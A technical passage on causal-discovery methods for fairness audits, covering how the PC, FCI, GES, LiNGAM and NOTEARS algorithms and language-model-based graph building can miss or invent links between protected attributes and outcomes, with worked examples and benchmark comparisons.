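PC tests sex and pay with nothing held fixed, finds them independent and deletes the link between them. Both are still linked to training. Because PC separated sex and pay without holding training fixed, it makes training a collider (sex → training ← pay). In this graph, pay affects training, and sex has no effect on pay by any route. The total effect of sex on pay is correctly zero, but an auditor would miss the direct effect of −0.5.

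Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and e and v each have a variance of 1. With training held fixed, the correlation between sex and pay is −0.22, which a test on 1,000 records would almost always detect. But PC doesn't run that test because it has already deleted the link between sex and pay.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but PC can also delete the link when the effects nearly cancel. With 1,000 records and α = 0.01, it would do so more often than not if the direct effect were anywhere between −0.68 and −0.32. An arrow from the outcome to something that happened earlier is a warning sign, and an auditor who sees one should check what happened to the link between the attribute and the outcome.

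### When one group is small

The correlation between a yes/no attribute and an outcome depends on how large the groups are. If two groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations and the smaller one has a share p of the records, the correlation is:

r = 0.2 × √(p(1 − p))

This is 0.1 for equal groups and 0.034 for a 3% minority. At α = 0.01, the expected T reaches the significance threshold at about 660 records for equal groups and about 5,700 for the 3% minority. At those sizes the test finds the link only half the time, because chance lowers T as often as it raises it. To find the link 80% of the time, the test needs about 1,160 and 10,000 records, respectively.

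A small group can produce the same backwards arrow as cancellation. Suppose race affects an outcome only through prior offences, and the minority makes up 3% of 5,000 records. The minority averages 0.5 standard deviations more prior offences, which have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, so the gap in the outcome is only 0.15 standard deviations. PC would almost certainly find that prior offences are linked to both race and the outcome. But 78% of the time it would delete the link between race and the outcome in the first round, which holds no other variables fixed.

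Deleting the link between race and the outcome is correct, since race has no direct effect, but the stored separating set is empty when it should contain prior offences. PC therefore treats prior offences as a collider and points the arrow from the outcome to prior offences. The graph links the right pairs of variables but no longer shows the indirect effect of race on the outcome.

### Other ways to search

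The FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes, also starts by deleting links with independence tests, but it draws weaker conclusions about arrows. It puts a circle at any end of a link where the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs. A link between sex and pay with a circle at sex and an arrowhead at pay means that sex affects pay, that a hidden variable affects them both, or that both are true.

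FCI can sometimes rule out the hidden cause. In the firm that pays by grade, sex and experience both point into grade, and grade points to pay. If a hidden cause affected both grade and pay, holding grade fixed would make sex and pay dependent. They are independent when grade is held fixed, so there is no such cause. Binkytė and colleagues call this pattern a Y-structure. FCI would need a measured variable that points into sex to apply the same reasoning to an arrow that starts at sex, and audit data rarely contain one. It therefore usually can't rule out a hidden cause behind the apparent effects of sex, however many records there are. Specifying that sex comes before pay doesn't help much, because that rules out pay as a cause of sex but not a hidden cause of both.

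GES works in the other direction. It starts with no links, adds whichever link improves a score the most, and continues until no addition helps. Then it removes links in the same way. The score is usually the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ln L − (k/2) × ln N

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of parameters and N is the number of records. The second term is a sparsity penalty, so a link improves the score only if the gain in fit exceeds the penalty for its parameters. GES also assumes faithfulness. Given enough data, it would produce the same false collider as PC in the cancellation example, because that graph fits as well as the true one and has one fewer link.

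GES penalizes a link more heavily the more parameters it adds, and columns with more categories add more parameters. If a yes/no outcome has no other causes in the graph, adding sex as a cause takes one more parameter, but adding a race column with five values takes four. If the outcome already has categorical causes, these numbers are multiplied by the number of combinations of those causes' values. GES can therefore favor a link from sex over a link from race partly because the race column has more values.

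LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) doesn't need faithfulness. It uses the fact that if X causes Y through a straight-line relationship with noise that isn't bell-shaped, the part of Y that X doesn't predict is independent of X, but the part of X that Y doesn't predict is not independent of Y. One version, DirectLiNGAM, puts the variables in causal order by repeatedly picking the one that is most independent of what it leaves unexplained in the others. It then regresses each variable on the earlier ones and drops small coefficients. In the cancellation example, with suitable noise, it would recover the direct effect of −0.5.

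Binkytė and colleagues tried these methods on simulated data with six variables and seven links. PC, FCI and GES found all the links and directed four of them. DirectLiNGAM directed all seven correctly when the noise was uniform but made several mistakes when the noise was bell-shaped. Even with uniform noise, lowering the cut-off for coefficients from 0.05 to 0.03 added a false link.

A yes/no outcome breaks LiNGAM's central assumption that the part of an effect its cause doesn't predict is independent of that cause. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women get a job offer. The part of the outcome that sex doesn't predict is 0.6 or −0.4 for a man and 0.8 or −0.2 for a woman. The spread of these values depends on sex, so they aren't independent of sex even though the arrow runs from sex to the offer. Binkytė and colleagues left LiNGAM out of their COMPAS and Adult analyses because those datasets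 mix numbers and categories. They used it on two datasets about places rather than people, where race is a continuous measure.

NOTEARS, which dates from 2018, replaces the link-by-link search with a single optimisation. It puts the strength of every possible arrow in a table of weights, W, and minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The solution must also satisfy:

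tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

W ∘ W contains the squared weights, d is the number of variables, and the equation holds exactly when the graph has no cycles.

A weakness of NOTEARS is that its squared error depends on the variables' units. With two variables and a negligible penalty, the best-fitting arrow always runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. If half of the people in a dataset are women, sex has a variance of 0.25. If a quarter of all the people earn above some threshold, a yes/no income column has a variance of 0.19, and NOTEARS would make income a cause of sex. With income in dollars, the arrow would run the other way. Users also typically delete arrows with weights below a cut-off, often 0.3. If the share earning above the threshold is 20 percentage points higher among men than women, an arrow from sex to income has a weight of 0.2 and would be deleted,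 no matter how many records there were.

*Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues, 2015) describes Suppes-Bayes causal networks (SBCNs), which were designed for discrimination analysis. They are based on the philosopher Patrick Suppes's idea that a cause comes before its effect and makes it more probable. Each value of each column becomes a separate yes/no variable, such as "female" or "low income", and the analyst supplies the order in time. The method first draws a candidate arrow from each variable to every later variable that it makes more probable, then uses BIC to remove arrows. Bonchi and colleagues warn that the candidates can include spurious causes, especially in small samples.

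This method suits yes/no attributes, but numbers have to be cut into ranges. People with "low hours" still work different hours, so holding that range fixed can leave part of an indirect effect looking direct, as happened with the inaccurate questionnaire. Splitting an attribute into two variables can also exaggerate the result, because an outcome even slightly more common among non-white people can have an arrow from "non-white" but not from "white". In Binkytė and colleagues' COMPAS analysis, the network split into two unconnected halves, with reoffending in the non-white half and not reoffending in the white half.

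Bonchi and colleagues measure discrimination by following random paths through the network and counting how often the paths reach the bad outcome first. In a half that contains only the bad outcome, every completed path reaches it, so the score would indicate total discrimination whether the real gap was 2 points or 50. Binkytė and colleagues therefore discarded the score and used the network as an ordinary causal graph.

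### How the threshold decides whether a link exists

PC's α and GES's penalty both set how strong the evidence for a link must be. If a link costs one parameter, GES keeps it when twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds ln N. A test at α = 0.01 requires the same quantity to exceed 6.63. Since ln N passes 6.63 at about 760 records, GES is stricter than PC at this α in larger datasets, and it gets stricter as the data grow.

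The table shows how large a gap between two groups has to be, in standard deviations of the outcome, for the search to keep the link between group and outcome more often than not. It assumes that no other variables are held fixed and that the link adds one parameter. The three sample sizes are those of the German credit, COMPAS and Adult datasets in Binkytė and colleagues' study.

| Records | Equal groups, α = 0.01 | Equal groups, BIC | 3% minority, α = 0.01 | 3% minority, BIC |
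|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 5,915 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 32,561 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues found a direct link between race and reoffending with PC and FCI, but not with GES or the SBCN. They suggest that the difference in thresholds is responsible, and the numbers are consistent with this. PC and FCI used α = 0.01, which requires a test statistic of 6.6 for a link that adds one parameter. GES and SBCNs use BIC, which requires 8.7 at this sample size. If the link added four parameters, the thresholds would be 13.3 for PC and FCI and 34.7 for GES and the SBCN, so a fairly strong link could appear in one graph and not in the other. An auditor who ran only GES would report a direct effect of exactly zero, because a graph without the link fixes the effect at zero instead of estimating it from the data.

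PC also tends to lose real links more readily than it adds false ones by chance. A real link has to survive every test that PC runs on it. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each of ten independent tests, it would survive all ten only 35% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the loss is usually smaller. A false link has to survive the test that holds the right variables fixed, and at α = 0.01 that happens only 1% of the time if the test suits the data. A false link at the protected attribute is therefore more likely to come from a hidden cause, a noisy column or an unsuitable test than from chance.

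For the 3% minority with 5,700 records, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the chance of finding the link from 50% to 73%, but it also makes false links that arise by chance five times as common. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes correct test decisions as arguably the most fragile of PC's assumptions in practice. It adds that analysts can do more about this assumption than the others, through the test, α and the sample size.

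*A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) objects to deleting a link because a test failed to detect a dependence. Doing so amounts to repeatedly "accepting the null" in tests that may have little power. The paper argues that a cautious analyst should prefer denser graphs, since effect estimates can still converge on the truth when a graph includes an unnecessary link.

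That is good advice for an auditor who goes on to estimate the direct effect, because a false link from race will then tend to produce an estimate near zero. But an auditor who treats the link itself as evidence of discrimination would find discrimination more often just because the graph has more links. Auditors can keep the conclusion from depending on α by leaving the link between attribute and outcome in the graph and reporting the size of the effect with its uncertainty.

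### How a missed dependence distorts the estimates

Failing to detect a real dependence (a type II error) can also distort the effects that remain in the graph. The last section described a firm in which a hidden skill affects both job grade and pay. If men at that firm now got only a tenth of a grade more than equally skilled women, one grade would still appear to be worth 1.5 units of pay instead of 1. Sex would appear to have a direct effect of −0.05 on pay, although it has none.

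With 10,000 records, a test at α = 0.01 would detect the link between sex and grade 83% of the time, but the apparent direct effect only 30% of the time. If the auditor knows that grade comes before pay, the likely graph is sex → grade → pay. This graph is correct except that it omits the hidden skill, which the auditor could wrongly conclude does not exist. It gives an effect of sex on pay of 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, when the true effect is 0.10. Keeping the false direct link would have given the right total, because the two errors cancel.

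*Type-II Errors of Independence Tests Can Lead to Arbitrarily Large Errors* (Cornia and Mooij, 2014) shows that in a simple setting of this kind, one missed dependence can make the estimated effect wrong by any amount. In the example, the apparent direct effect is small because sex has little effect on grade, but the error in the estimated value of a grade doesn't depend on how much sex affects grade. That error grows with the effect of skill on pay, while the dependence becomes only a little easier to detect, because skill also makes pay more variable. More records help in any particular case, but no number is enough for every case, since the dependence could always be weaker.

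*A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) proves a more reassuring result, that effect estimates can still be right when the search misses links. The assumption in the title is, roughly, that when three variables are all linked to one another, an association can be weak only if the link is weak. That excludes the cancellation example, in which a direct effect of −0.5 leaves no association. The proof also assumes no hidden common causes, which excludes the unrecorded skill. Where these assumptions hold, the links that a search misses should be weak, so missing them should affect the estimates little. But an auditor who has to say whether a direct link exists would still get the wrong answer if the search missed it.

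### Two studies of Adult that disagree

Zanna and colleagues compared three algorithms on the Adult data. FCI fully directed only the path from marital status to salary, while PC and GES both found a path from sex to salary. PC's graph contains a direct arrow from sex to salary, as well as indirect paths through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES's graph is much sparser and also has the direct arrow from sex, but it has no directed path from race to salary. Zanna and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate how the choice of method shapes a finding, not to explain what determines income.

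FCI's result is less informative about sex than it looks. Sex and age can both point into marital status, which gives FCI the pattern it needs to direct an arrow from marital status to salary. Nothing in the data can do that for sex. Similarly, GES may have dropped race because Adult's race column has five values and most people in it are white. With 32,561 records, a link that costs four parameters has to reach 41.6 on the scale where a one-parameter link from sex needs 10.4. (This applies if GES treated race as a set of categories.)

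The 2023 study by Binkytė and colleagues found the opposite for sex. Only the SBCN included a direct link between sex and income, while PC, FCI and GES left it out. The SBCN's link could come from its coarse categories, such as "not married" and "low hours", which leave much of the difference between men and women unaccounted for. The disagreement over PC and GES is harder to explain.

Binkytė and colleagues used columns for age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, working hours and income, while Zanna and colleagues also included race, occupation and relationship. With perfect tests, extra columns can't create a link between sex and income, because whatever separated the two before is still available, but with real tests they might. The relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it nearly duplicates sex and marital status combined. If it makes marital status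 look redundant, PC can delete the link between marital status and income, and then it no longer tests marital status when it looks for separators among income's neighbours.

A different significance level is unlikely to be the whole explanation. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and about a quarter of the people have a high income. With 32,561 records, a simple test would keep the link between sex and income if the gap between men's and women's high-income rates were at least 1.3 percentage points at α = 0.01, or 1.0 at α = 0.05. With BIC, the minimum would be 1.6. Using all 48,842 records would lower these minimums by just under a fifth. The choice of test or significance level matters only if the gap is very small after holding the other columns fixed.

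The time order of the variables could explain an arrow's direction better than its existence. Binkytė and colleagues put age and sex first, education and marital status second, and all other variables last. Zanna and colleagues mention no such order.

The remaining possible explanations are the test and the score. Binkytė and colleagues used versions designed for mixed data. Zanna and colleagues don't state which test, score, significance level or software they used. If their software treated marital status, relationship and occupation as numbers, a false direct link from sex would be unsurprising, as the alphabetical coding example shows. But the error could also lie in the 2023 study by Binkytė and colleagues, because its mixed-data methods spread the records over many combinations of categories and may have missed a real link.

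Since the Adult dataset is public, anyone can investigate by starting from the 2023 set-up and changing one thing at a time, first the coding of the categories, then the extra columns, then α and the order in time. If the link from sex appears as soon as marital status is coded as a number, the coding produced it. If the link appears only when the relationship column is added, the auditor should check which links PC deleted just before.

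## Asking a language model for links: what the benchmark evidence shows

PC and GES treat a column called "sex" the same as one called "x7". A language model can use the names, because its training text includes a lot about sex, schooling and pay. This makes it attractive when the data are too few or too noisy for statistical tests. But it can also answer confidently about an employer that its training text doesn't cover.

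### How the questions work

The simplest method asks the model, for each pair of variables, whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. For n variables this takes n(n − 1)/2 requests, or 105 for a dataset with 15 columns. Breadth-first expansion needs at most n + 1 requests. It first asks which variables have no causes among the others, then what each of those causes, then what each newly reached variable causes. Every request includes the links found so far, so an early mistake can affect later answers. In their basic form, neither method uses the dataset's records.

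The wording of the question matters because an arrow from sex to income in an audit stands for a direct effect, but the right answer to "Does sex cause income?" is yes even if the whole effect runs through education. A model that answered every such question correctly would link each variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly, and an auditor would mistake indirect effects for direct ones.

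Zanna and Sano built a hybrid that uses the data to decide which question to ask next. It gives each pair of variables a score:

S = w₁ × (MI + PCorr)/2 + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × 1.5/(1 + times asked)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and PCorr is their partial correlation. The confidence term depends on the probability the model assigned to its previous answer about the pair. The hybrid queries the model about the highest-scoring pair it hasn't yet queried. If the model answers yes, the hybrid adds the link unless it would create a cycle.

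The data therefore affect which questions the model is asked, but they can't change its answers. The model's confidence has little effect at this stage because a new pair has no previous answer. The last term is 1.5 × w₃ for every new pair, so their order depends only on the statistics.

### Zanna and Sano's benchmark

Zanna and Sano tested the hybrid and six other methods on a simulated version of the Adult data with a known graph of 15 variables and 28 links. They released the study in June 2025 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026. In the graph, sex and race each have a direct link to income, but age does not. Another 25 indirect paths lead to income from these three variables.

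The researchers then added random noise to the numerical columns and replaced 5% of the entries in each categorical column with a wrong category. They also included a hidden cause, standing for something like privilege, that affects years of education, capital gains, working hours and income. They generated four datasets with different random seeds and averaged the results. The language model was a January 2024 version of GPT-4.

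In the table, precision is the share of a method's links that are in the true graph, and recall is the share of the true links that the method found. DAGMA is a newer method related to NOTEARS. The last column is a bias score, explained below.

| Method | Links | Precision | Recall | Direct paths | Indirect paths | C_bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 28 | – | – | 2 | 25 | 28.5 |
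| Hybrid | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 2 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Breadth-first | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 3 | 44 | 20.7 |
| Pairwise | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 3 | 222 | 40.0 |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0 | 45 | 14.0 |
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.141 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both non-hybrid language-model methods found the direct links from sex and race but added a false one from age. An auditor who used either graph would report direct age discrimination that the simulation doesn't contain. PC and GES missed both true direct links, so an auditor who relied on them would find no direct discrimination. Only the hybrid found both true direct links without adding a false one, but it found just 3 indirect paths, while the true graph has 25.

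NOTEARS and DAGMA found no path from any of the three attributes to income. An arrow picked at random has a 13% chance (28 in 210) of being in the true graph, so DAGMA's precision was close to chance and NOTEARS's was lower. Zanna and Sano attribute these results to cautious thresholds and a strict reliance on associations in the data. If the columns were not rescaled, NOTEARS may also have drawn arrows from income to race and sex, because income has the smallest variance of the three (about 0.17, against 0.19 and 0.22).

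Zanna and Sano say the false link from age to income comes from the model's prior beliefs and the lack of structural constraints. But age does cause income indirectly in the true graph, through years of education and marital status. A model that answered every question correctly, but counted indirect causes, would draw 50 links, including the one from age to income. Only 22 of those are missing from the true graph, and the pairwise method drew about 46 wrong links, so counting indirect causes can't explain all of its errors. It is still a simpler explanation for the age link than prejudice about age.

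### Why a wrong graph can score close to the truth

Zanna and Sano summarise each graph with a single number:

C_bias = total effect / Var(Y)

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of the protected attributes, and Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome. The true graph scores 28.5. Breadth-first expansion comes closest, at 20.7, although two thirds of its links are wrong. The hybrid has by far the best precision but scores only 4.6.

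This can happen because C_bias adds all the effects together, so false paths can make up for missing ones. The difference in C_bias between the hybrid and the two plain language-model methods comes from indirect effects, which are 0.25 for the hybrid, 2.93 for breadth-first expansion and 6.14 for the pairwise method. Zanna and Sano suggest that the false age link inflated the scores of the two plain methods, but the direct effect is 0.519 for all three methods, and the hybrid has no age link. They also warn that C_bias can make poor methods look good, and they recommend examining individual paths.

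The score also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose being a man raises the chance of a job offer by 10 percentage points. C_bias is 0.4 if half of the applicants get an offer and 2.1 if 5% do.

Some of the effects behind the scores are hard to interpret. Changing someone's sex, race or age can't change their probability of a high income by more than 1, so the three total effects can't add up to more than 3. But the reported total for the true graph is 4.89. For GES, the reported total is 6.29, even though the direct effect is about 0 and the indirect effect is 2.89.

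In the earlier paper, Zanna and Sano calculated C_bias for the real Adult data, which has no true graph for comparison. It ranged from 0.0006 for breadth-first expansion to 2.09 for the pairwise method. PC scored almost the same, 2.07, but its graph had 33 paths from the protected attributes to salary, compared with 404 in the pairwise graph. The hybrid scored 0.04, and its graph had one direct path, no indirect paths and no path from race.

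### How much the benchmark can show

The appendix to the simulation study seems inconsistent about age. One table gives the causes of income as "all above", which would include age and bring the graph to 30 links. The table for the noisy data lists 12 causes, not including age. This second table gives exactly 28 links, 2 direct paths and 25 indirect ones, so it matches the graph that Zanna and Sano used for scoring. Under that graph, the direct link from age to income is false.

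A bigger problem is that the rule for generating income gives a high income only to people who are coded 0 for both sex and race (apparently white men) and who also have large capital gains, at least 14 years of education and more than 40 working hours a week, with some allowance for the hidden cause. Before the noise is added, no woman or non-white person has a high income, whereas real discrimination is rarely so absolute.

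The rule also uses only 5 of the 12 listed causes. The other seven, which include marital status and occupation, have "true" links to income that the process behind the data doesn't contain. A method that correctly left them out would have a recall of at most 75%. (Another formula in the appendix leaves out sex and race too, and under that one there would be no direct discrimination to find.)

Even the two direct links that the rule does contain are nearly impossible to detect in the clean data. The simulation gives one occupation to all US-born white men and to nobody else, and hardly anyone outside that occupation can have large enough capital gains. Once you know a person's occupation, their sex and race tell you almost nothing more about their income. A perfect independence test would therefore lead PC to delete both direct links. The wrong category labels bring back some of the association,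 as errors in a mediator do, but the links were still hard for PC and GES to detect.

The language model could find these links because it answered from the column names. Zanna and Sano based their graph on earlier fairness research, which is probably also covered in the model's training data. The missing experiment is a simulation with the same columns in which sex and race have no direct effect on income. Sex would still be associated with income through education and working hours, so the hybrid method would probably still query the model about that link. If the model still answered that the link was direct, its success in the original benchmark would show only that it predicts discrimination by default.

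The simulation may also partly explain the hybrid's correct answer on age. The hybrid ran for 40 to 100 rounds, which limited how many of the 210 possible arrows it could ask about. Its minimum score for asking a question had no such effect, because the last term of the formula is enough to keep every new pair above that minimum. In the simulated data, age changes the chance of a high income by at most a few percentage points, so a question about age and income would come late, if at all. It would come much earlier in the real Adult data, where age and income are clearly associated.

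Finally, Zanna and Sano tuned the hybrid's settings against the true graph, which an auditor does not have. They ran 200 trials on each dataset and reported the one with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They tried five settings each for NOTEARS and DAGMA, and they mention no tuning for the other methods.

The hybrid's F1 was 0.585, about 0.11 higher than that of the runner-up, GES (0.473). Luck could account for much of this lead, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. When Nagesh and colleagues repeated their language-model searches, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.03 and 0.10. If it was 0.04 here, the best of 200 otherwise identical runs would beat the average run by about 0.11.

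### Stereotypes and memorised graphs

The model could repeat stereotypes about women or older people from its training text, and these could become links regardless of what happens at the firm being audited. Zanna and Sano acknowledge this risk and say their statistical weights and confidence scores address it. But these only affect the order of the questions, so a yes based on a stereotype still adds a link.

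The nearest direct evidence comes from *BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested four models from 2024 with questions such as who is more likely to be the main caregiver for elderly parents, and told the models to draw the causal graph behind each answer. They counted an answer as correct if it avoided naming a group or added enough context. The models answered only 3% to 14% of these questions correctly, and nearly all the wrong answers came with a graph containing a path from a protected attribute to the outcome. When asked to recommend a job based on someone's first name, the models often guessed the person's group from the name and reasoned from that guess.

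This shows that the models readily draw such paths, but not that the paths are false. Xie and colleagues call a graph biased if a protected attribute affects an outcome that ought to be fair. Women may do more caregiving because of their sex, and an audit of caregiving would need that link. The questions were also leading. Another language model was told to write questions that models would answer with bias, and most were "who" questions. When they weren't told to draw a graph, the two strongest models answered correctly 27% and 30% of the time.

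The evidence on memorised graphs is stronger, though not for fairness data. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave a model the name of a published graph and its variables, and asked it for the links. For Asia, an eight-variable textbook graph about lung disease, the model reproduced every link. For Child, a medical graph with 20 variables, its F1 score was only 0.44, although it could list all the variables from the graph's name alone.

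On four graphs published after 2021, the model scored zero on the same test. Those scores are suspiciously low, because breadth-first expansion reached an F1 of 0.56 on one of the four, a graph about Alzheimer's disease, using only what the model had learned in training. The test may have made the model less likely to give reasonable guesses. Even so, breadth-first expansion did much better on Asia, a well-known graph, with an F1 of 0.93, so published scores on such graphs probably overstate how well these methods would do on an auditor's data.

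Later studies suggest that memorisation varies a lot between graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no recall of four others. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, found no sign that memorised graphs explained its results. None of these studies tested Adult or COMPAS. Neither dataset has a verified graph, but fairness papers have proposed many, and a model asked about a particular employer could reproduce one that doesn't fit that employer.

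Combining the model with data helps only if the data can remove a link. Srivastava and colleagues ran PC but prevented it from deleting any link the language model had proposed, even when a test found independence. This raised F1 on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.56 for the model alone to between 0.66 and 0.73. In an audit, however, the same restriction would make a false link from sex to the outcome permanent. The hybrid method in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma et al., 2026) is more cautious because, like FCI, it can leave ambiguous links undecided.

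### A better graph and a worse verdict

Language models can also leave out links that an audit needs. Nagesh and colleagues tested this on the Alzheimer's graph, which has 11 variables and the 19 links that at least two of five experts agreed on. The data are simulated from this reference graph. The protected attribute is sex, and the outcome is the score on the MoCA, a cognitive test. In this graph, sex affects the score only through brain volume, with a total effect of −0.572.

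In their method, Graph-of-Thoughts, they ask the model for three complete graphs, have it merge the best two, and then ask it to improve the result. They compared this with pairwise questions and breadth-first expansion, running each method five times with GPT-4o mini. For each graph, they estimated the effect of sex from 100 records and classified it as negative, positive or no clear effect.

| Method | Mean F1 | Runs with the true path | Runs with a false direct link | Runs with the right verdict | Range of total effect |
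|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.586 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.604 to 0.520 |
| Breadth-first | 0.653 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.782 to 0 |
| Graph-of-Thoughts | 0.691 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.053 |

Graph-of-Thoughts had the best average F1 but reached the wrong verdict in all five runs. In four of them, sex had no links, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The link from sex to brain volume is only one of 19, so leaving it out barely affects F1 but removes the entire effect of sex.

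Nagesh and colleagues traced the loss through their logs. All 15 first drafts contained at least one link from sex, but only one draft had the link from sex to brain volume. The merged graph still had a link from sex in four runs. In the improvement step, the model had instructions to remove links that were "weakly justified", and it deleted every link from sex in three of those four runs. The same step raised the average F1.

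The prompts may explain why the errors differ so much from those in Zanna and Sano's study. The Graph-of-Thoughts prompts specified direct causes only and a sparse graph, while the hybrid's prompts asked only whether one variable caused another. Pairwise questions added false direct links in both studies, and in one run here they even led to a confident verdict with the wrong sign.

A correct verdict didn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Among the statistical methods, only GES correctly reported a negative effect, but its graph had nine routes from sex to the test score, and the true route had the wrong sign. The other routes happened to outweigh it.

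This is one path in one simulated dataset, with a small model from 2024, so it can't show how often such errors occur. But auditors can easily check for a protected attribute with no links. Nagesh and colleagues also suggest a rule that keeps links from protected attributes unless the model gives a reason to delete them.

### What newer models change

Current models are much better at sorting variables into the categories of the standard fairness model. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) gave five models a protected attribute and a list of other variables. The models had to pick out the variables that the attribute doesn't affect and put the rest in causal order. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph exactly in 51 of 60 attempts across 12 graphs. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, did so in 36 attempts, and Llama 3-8B in 7.

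Five of Astra's nine misses were about whether working hours come before or after type of employer. Both are mediators, so their order doesn't matter for the audit. The other four came from a content moderation example, where it was hard to tell whether a message's content is a mediator or a background variable, a choice that does matter for the audit.

Okanović and colleagues automatically connect the protected attribute to every later variable, so the test can't show whether Astra would wrongly add a direct link. These automatic connections suit an auditor who plans to estimate the direct effect from data, but not one who wants to use the model to determine whether the effect exists.

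An auditor who wants to ask the model that question can first test it on a decision known to ignore the attribute. For example, the auditor can describe an exam that a computer marks without any information about the candidates, and ask for the direct causes of the mark given the candidate's answers. If the model links sex to the mark, its answer about the employer shouldn't count as evidence of discrimination.

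## Directing the links: confounder or mediator

Even when a search links the right variables, the direction of each link still has to be determined. The direction of a link between a variable and the protected attribute can make that variable a mediator or a confounder, and the data often can't show which it is, however many records there are.

### Graphs that no test can tell apart

Suppose A causes C and C causes Y. A and Y then correlate, but the correlation disappears among people with the same value of C. The same happens if C causes both A and Y, or if Y causes C and C causes A. These three graphs imply the same independences, so they belong to the same equivalence class. The graph in which A and Y both cause C belongs to a different class, because A and Y are then independent overall but dependent among people with the same value of C.

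Two graphs without hidden variables are in the same Markov equivalence class exactly when they link the same pairs and have the same colliders between unlinked variables. Independence tests can therefore direct a link only if pointing it the other way would add or remove such a collider, or complete a cycle. Where a link's direction differs between graphs in a class, PC and GES draw the link without an arrowhead.

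Colliders of this kind are scarce around a protected attribute. Almost no variable in an auditor's data causes sex or race, so the search usually needs a covariate with another cause that isn't linked to the attribute. Experience was that other cause in the firm that promoted people by sex and experience. If the attribute, the covariate and the outcome are all linked to one another, each of their six orders gives an equivalent graph. Knowing that the outcome comes last leaves two orders, one with the attribute first and one with the covariate first.

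In the simulation by Binkytė and colleagues, PC, FCI and GES left three of the seven links undirected even with 100,000 records. More records would not have helped, because reversing some of the arrows and adjusting the weights and noise can produce exactly the same joint distribution. The three links form a chain, X4 – X2 – X1 – X3. Four of the eight ways to direct them would create a new collider, which leaves four possibilities. One outside fact can settle more than one link. If an analyst knew that X1 came before X2, the arrow from X2 to X4 would follow, since X2 would otherwise be a collider.

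More records make the search more likely to find the right class of graphs. LiNGAM can pick a single graph from that class, but not reliably when the outcome is yes/no.

### One table, two graphs

This example uses 1,000 invented loan applicants. A is race, with two groups of equal size. C is 1 for people who grew up in a wealthy neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else.

| Group | Neighbourhood | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
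|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | Wealthy (C = 1) | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| A = 1 | Other (C = 0) | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| A = 0 | Wealthy (C = 1) | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| A = 0 | Other (C = 0) | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The bank approves 54% of the first group and 32% of the second, a gap of 0.22.

The table could have come from a process in which race affects where people grow up. Half of the people belong to each group, and 80% of the first group and 40% of the second grow up in wealthy neighbourhoods. The bank then applies the approval rates in the last column. In this process, neighbourhood is a mediator, and the whole gap of 0.22 is an effect of race because there is no confounding. The direct effect is 0.10, because race changes the approval rate by 10 percentage points in both kinds of neighbourhood. The indirect effect, through neighbourhood, is (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12.

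Another process starts with the neighbourhood. Sixty percent of applicants grow up in a wealthy one, and two thirds of them belong to the first group, compared with a quarter of the other applicants. The bank's approval rates are the same as before. The top row again has 600 × ⅔ = 400 applicants, and the other rows match too. But neighbourhood is now a confounder, so the total effect is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

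| Measure | C is a mediator (A → C) | C is a confounder (C → A) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total effect | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect | 0.12 | 0 |
| Spurious effect | 0 | 0.12 |

The two graphs differ only in what they predict would happen under an intervention, so counts of existing applicants can't show which graph is right. If everyone belonged to the first group, the bank would approve 54% of applicants under the first graph and 48% under the second.

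The direct effect is the same in both columns because race changes the approval rate by the same amount in both neighbourhoods. So an auditor who only wants to know whether this bank treats similar applicants alike doesn't need to know the direction of the link. When race matters more in one group than another, as with the teacher numbers, the direct effect also depends on the direction. If the bank used the second group's approval rates for everyone, a gap of 0.12 would remain under either graph, but the direction determines whether that gap is an effect of race.

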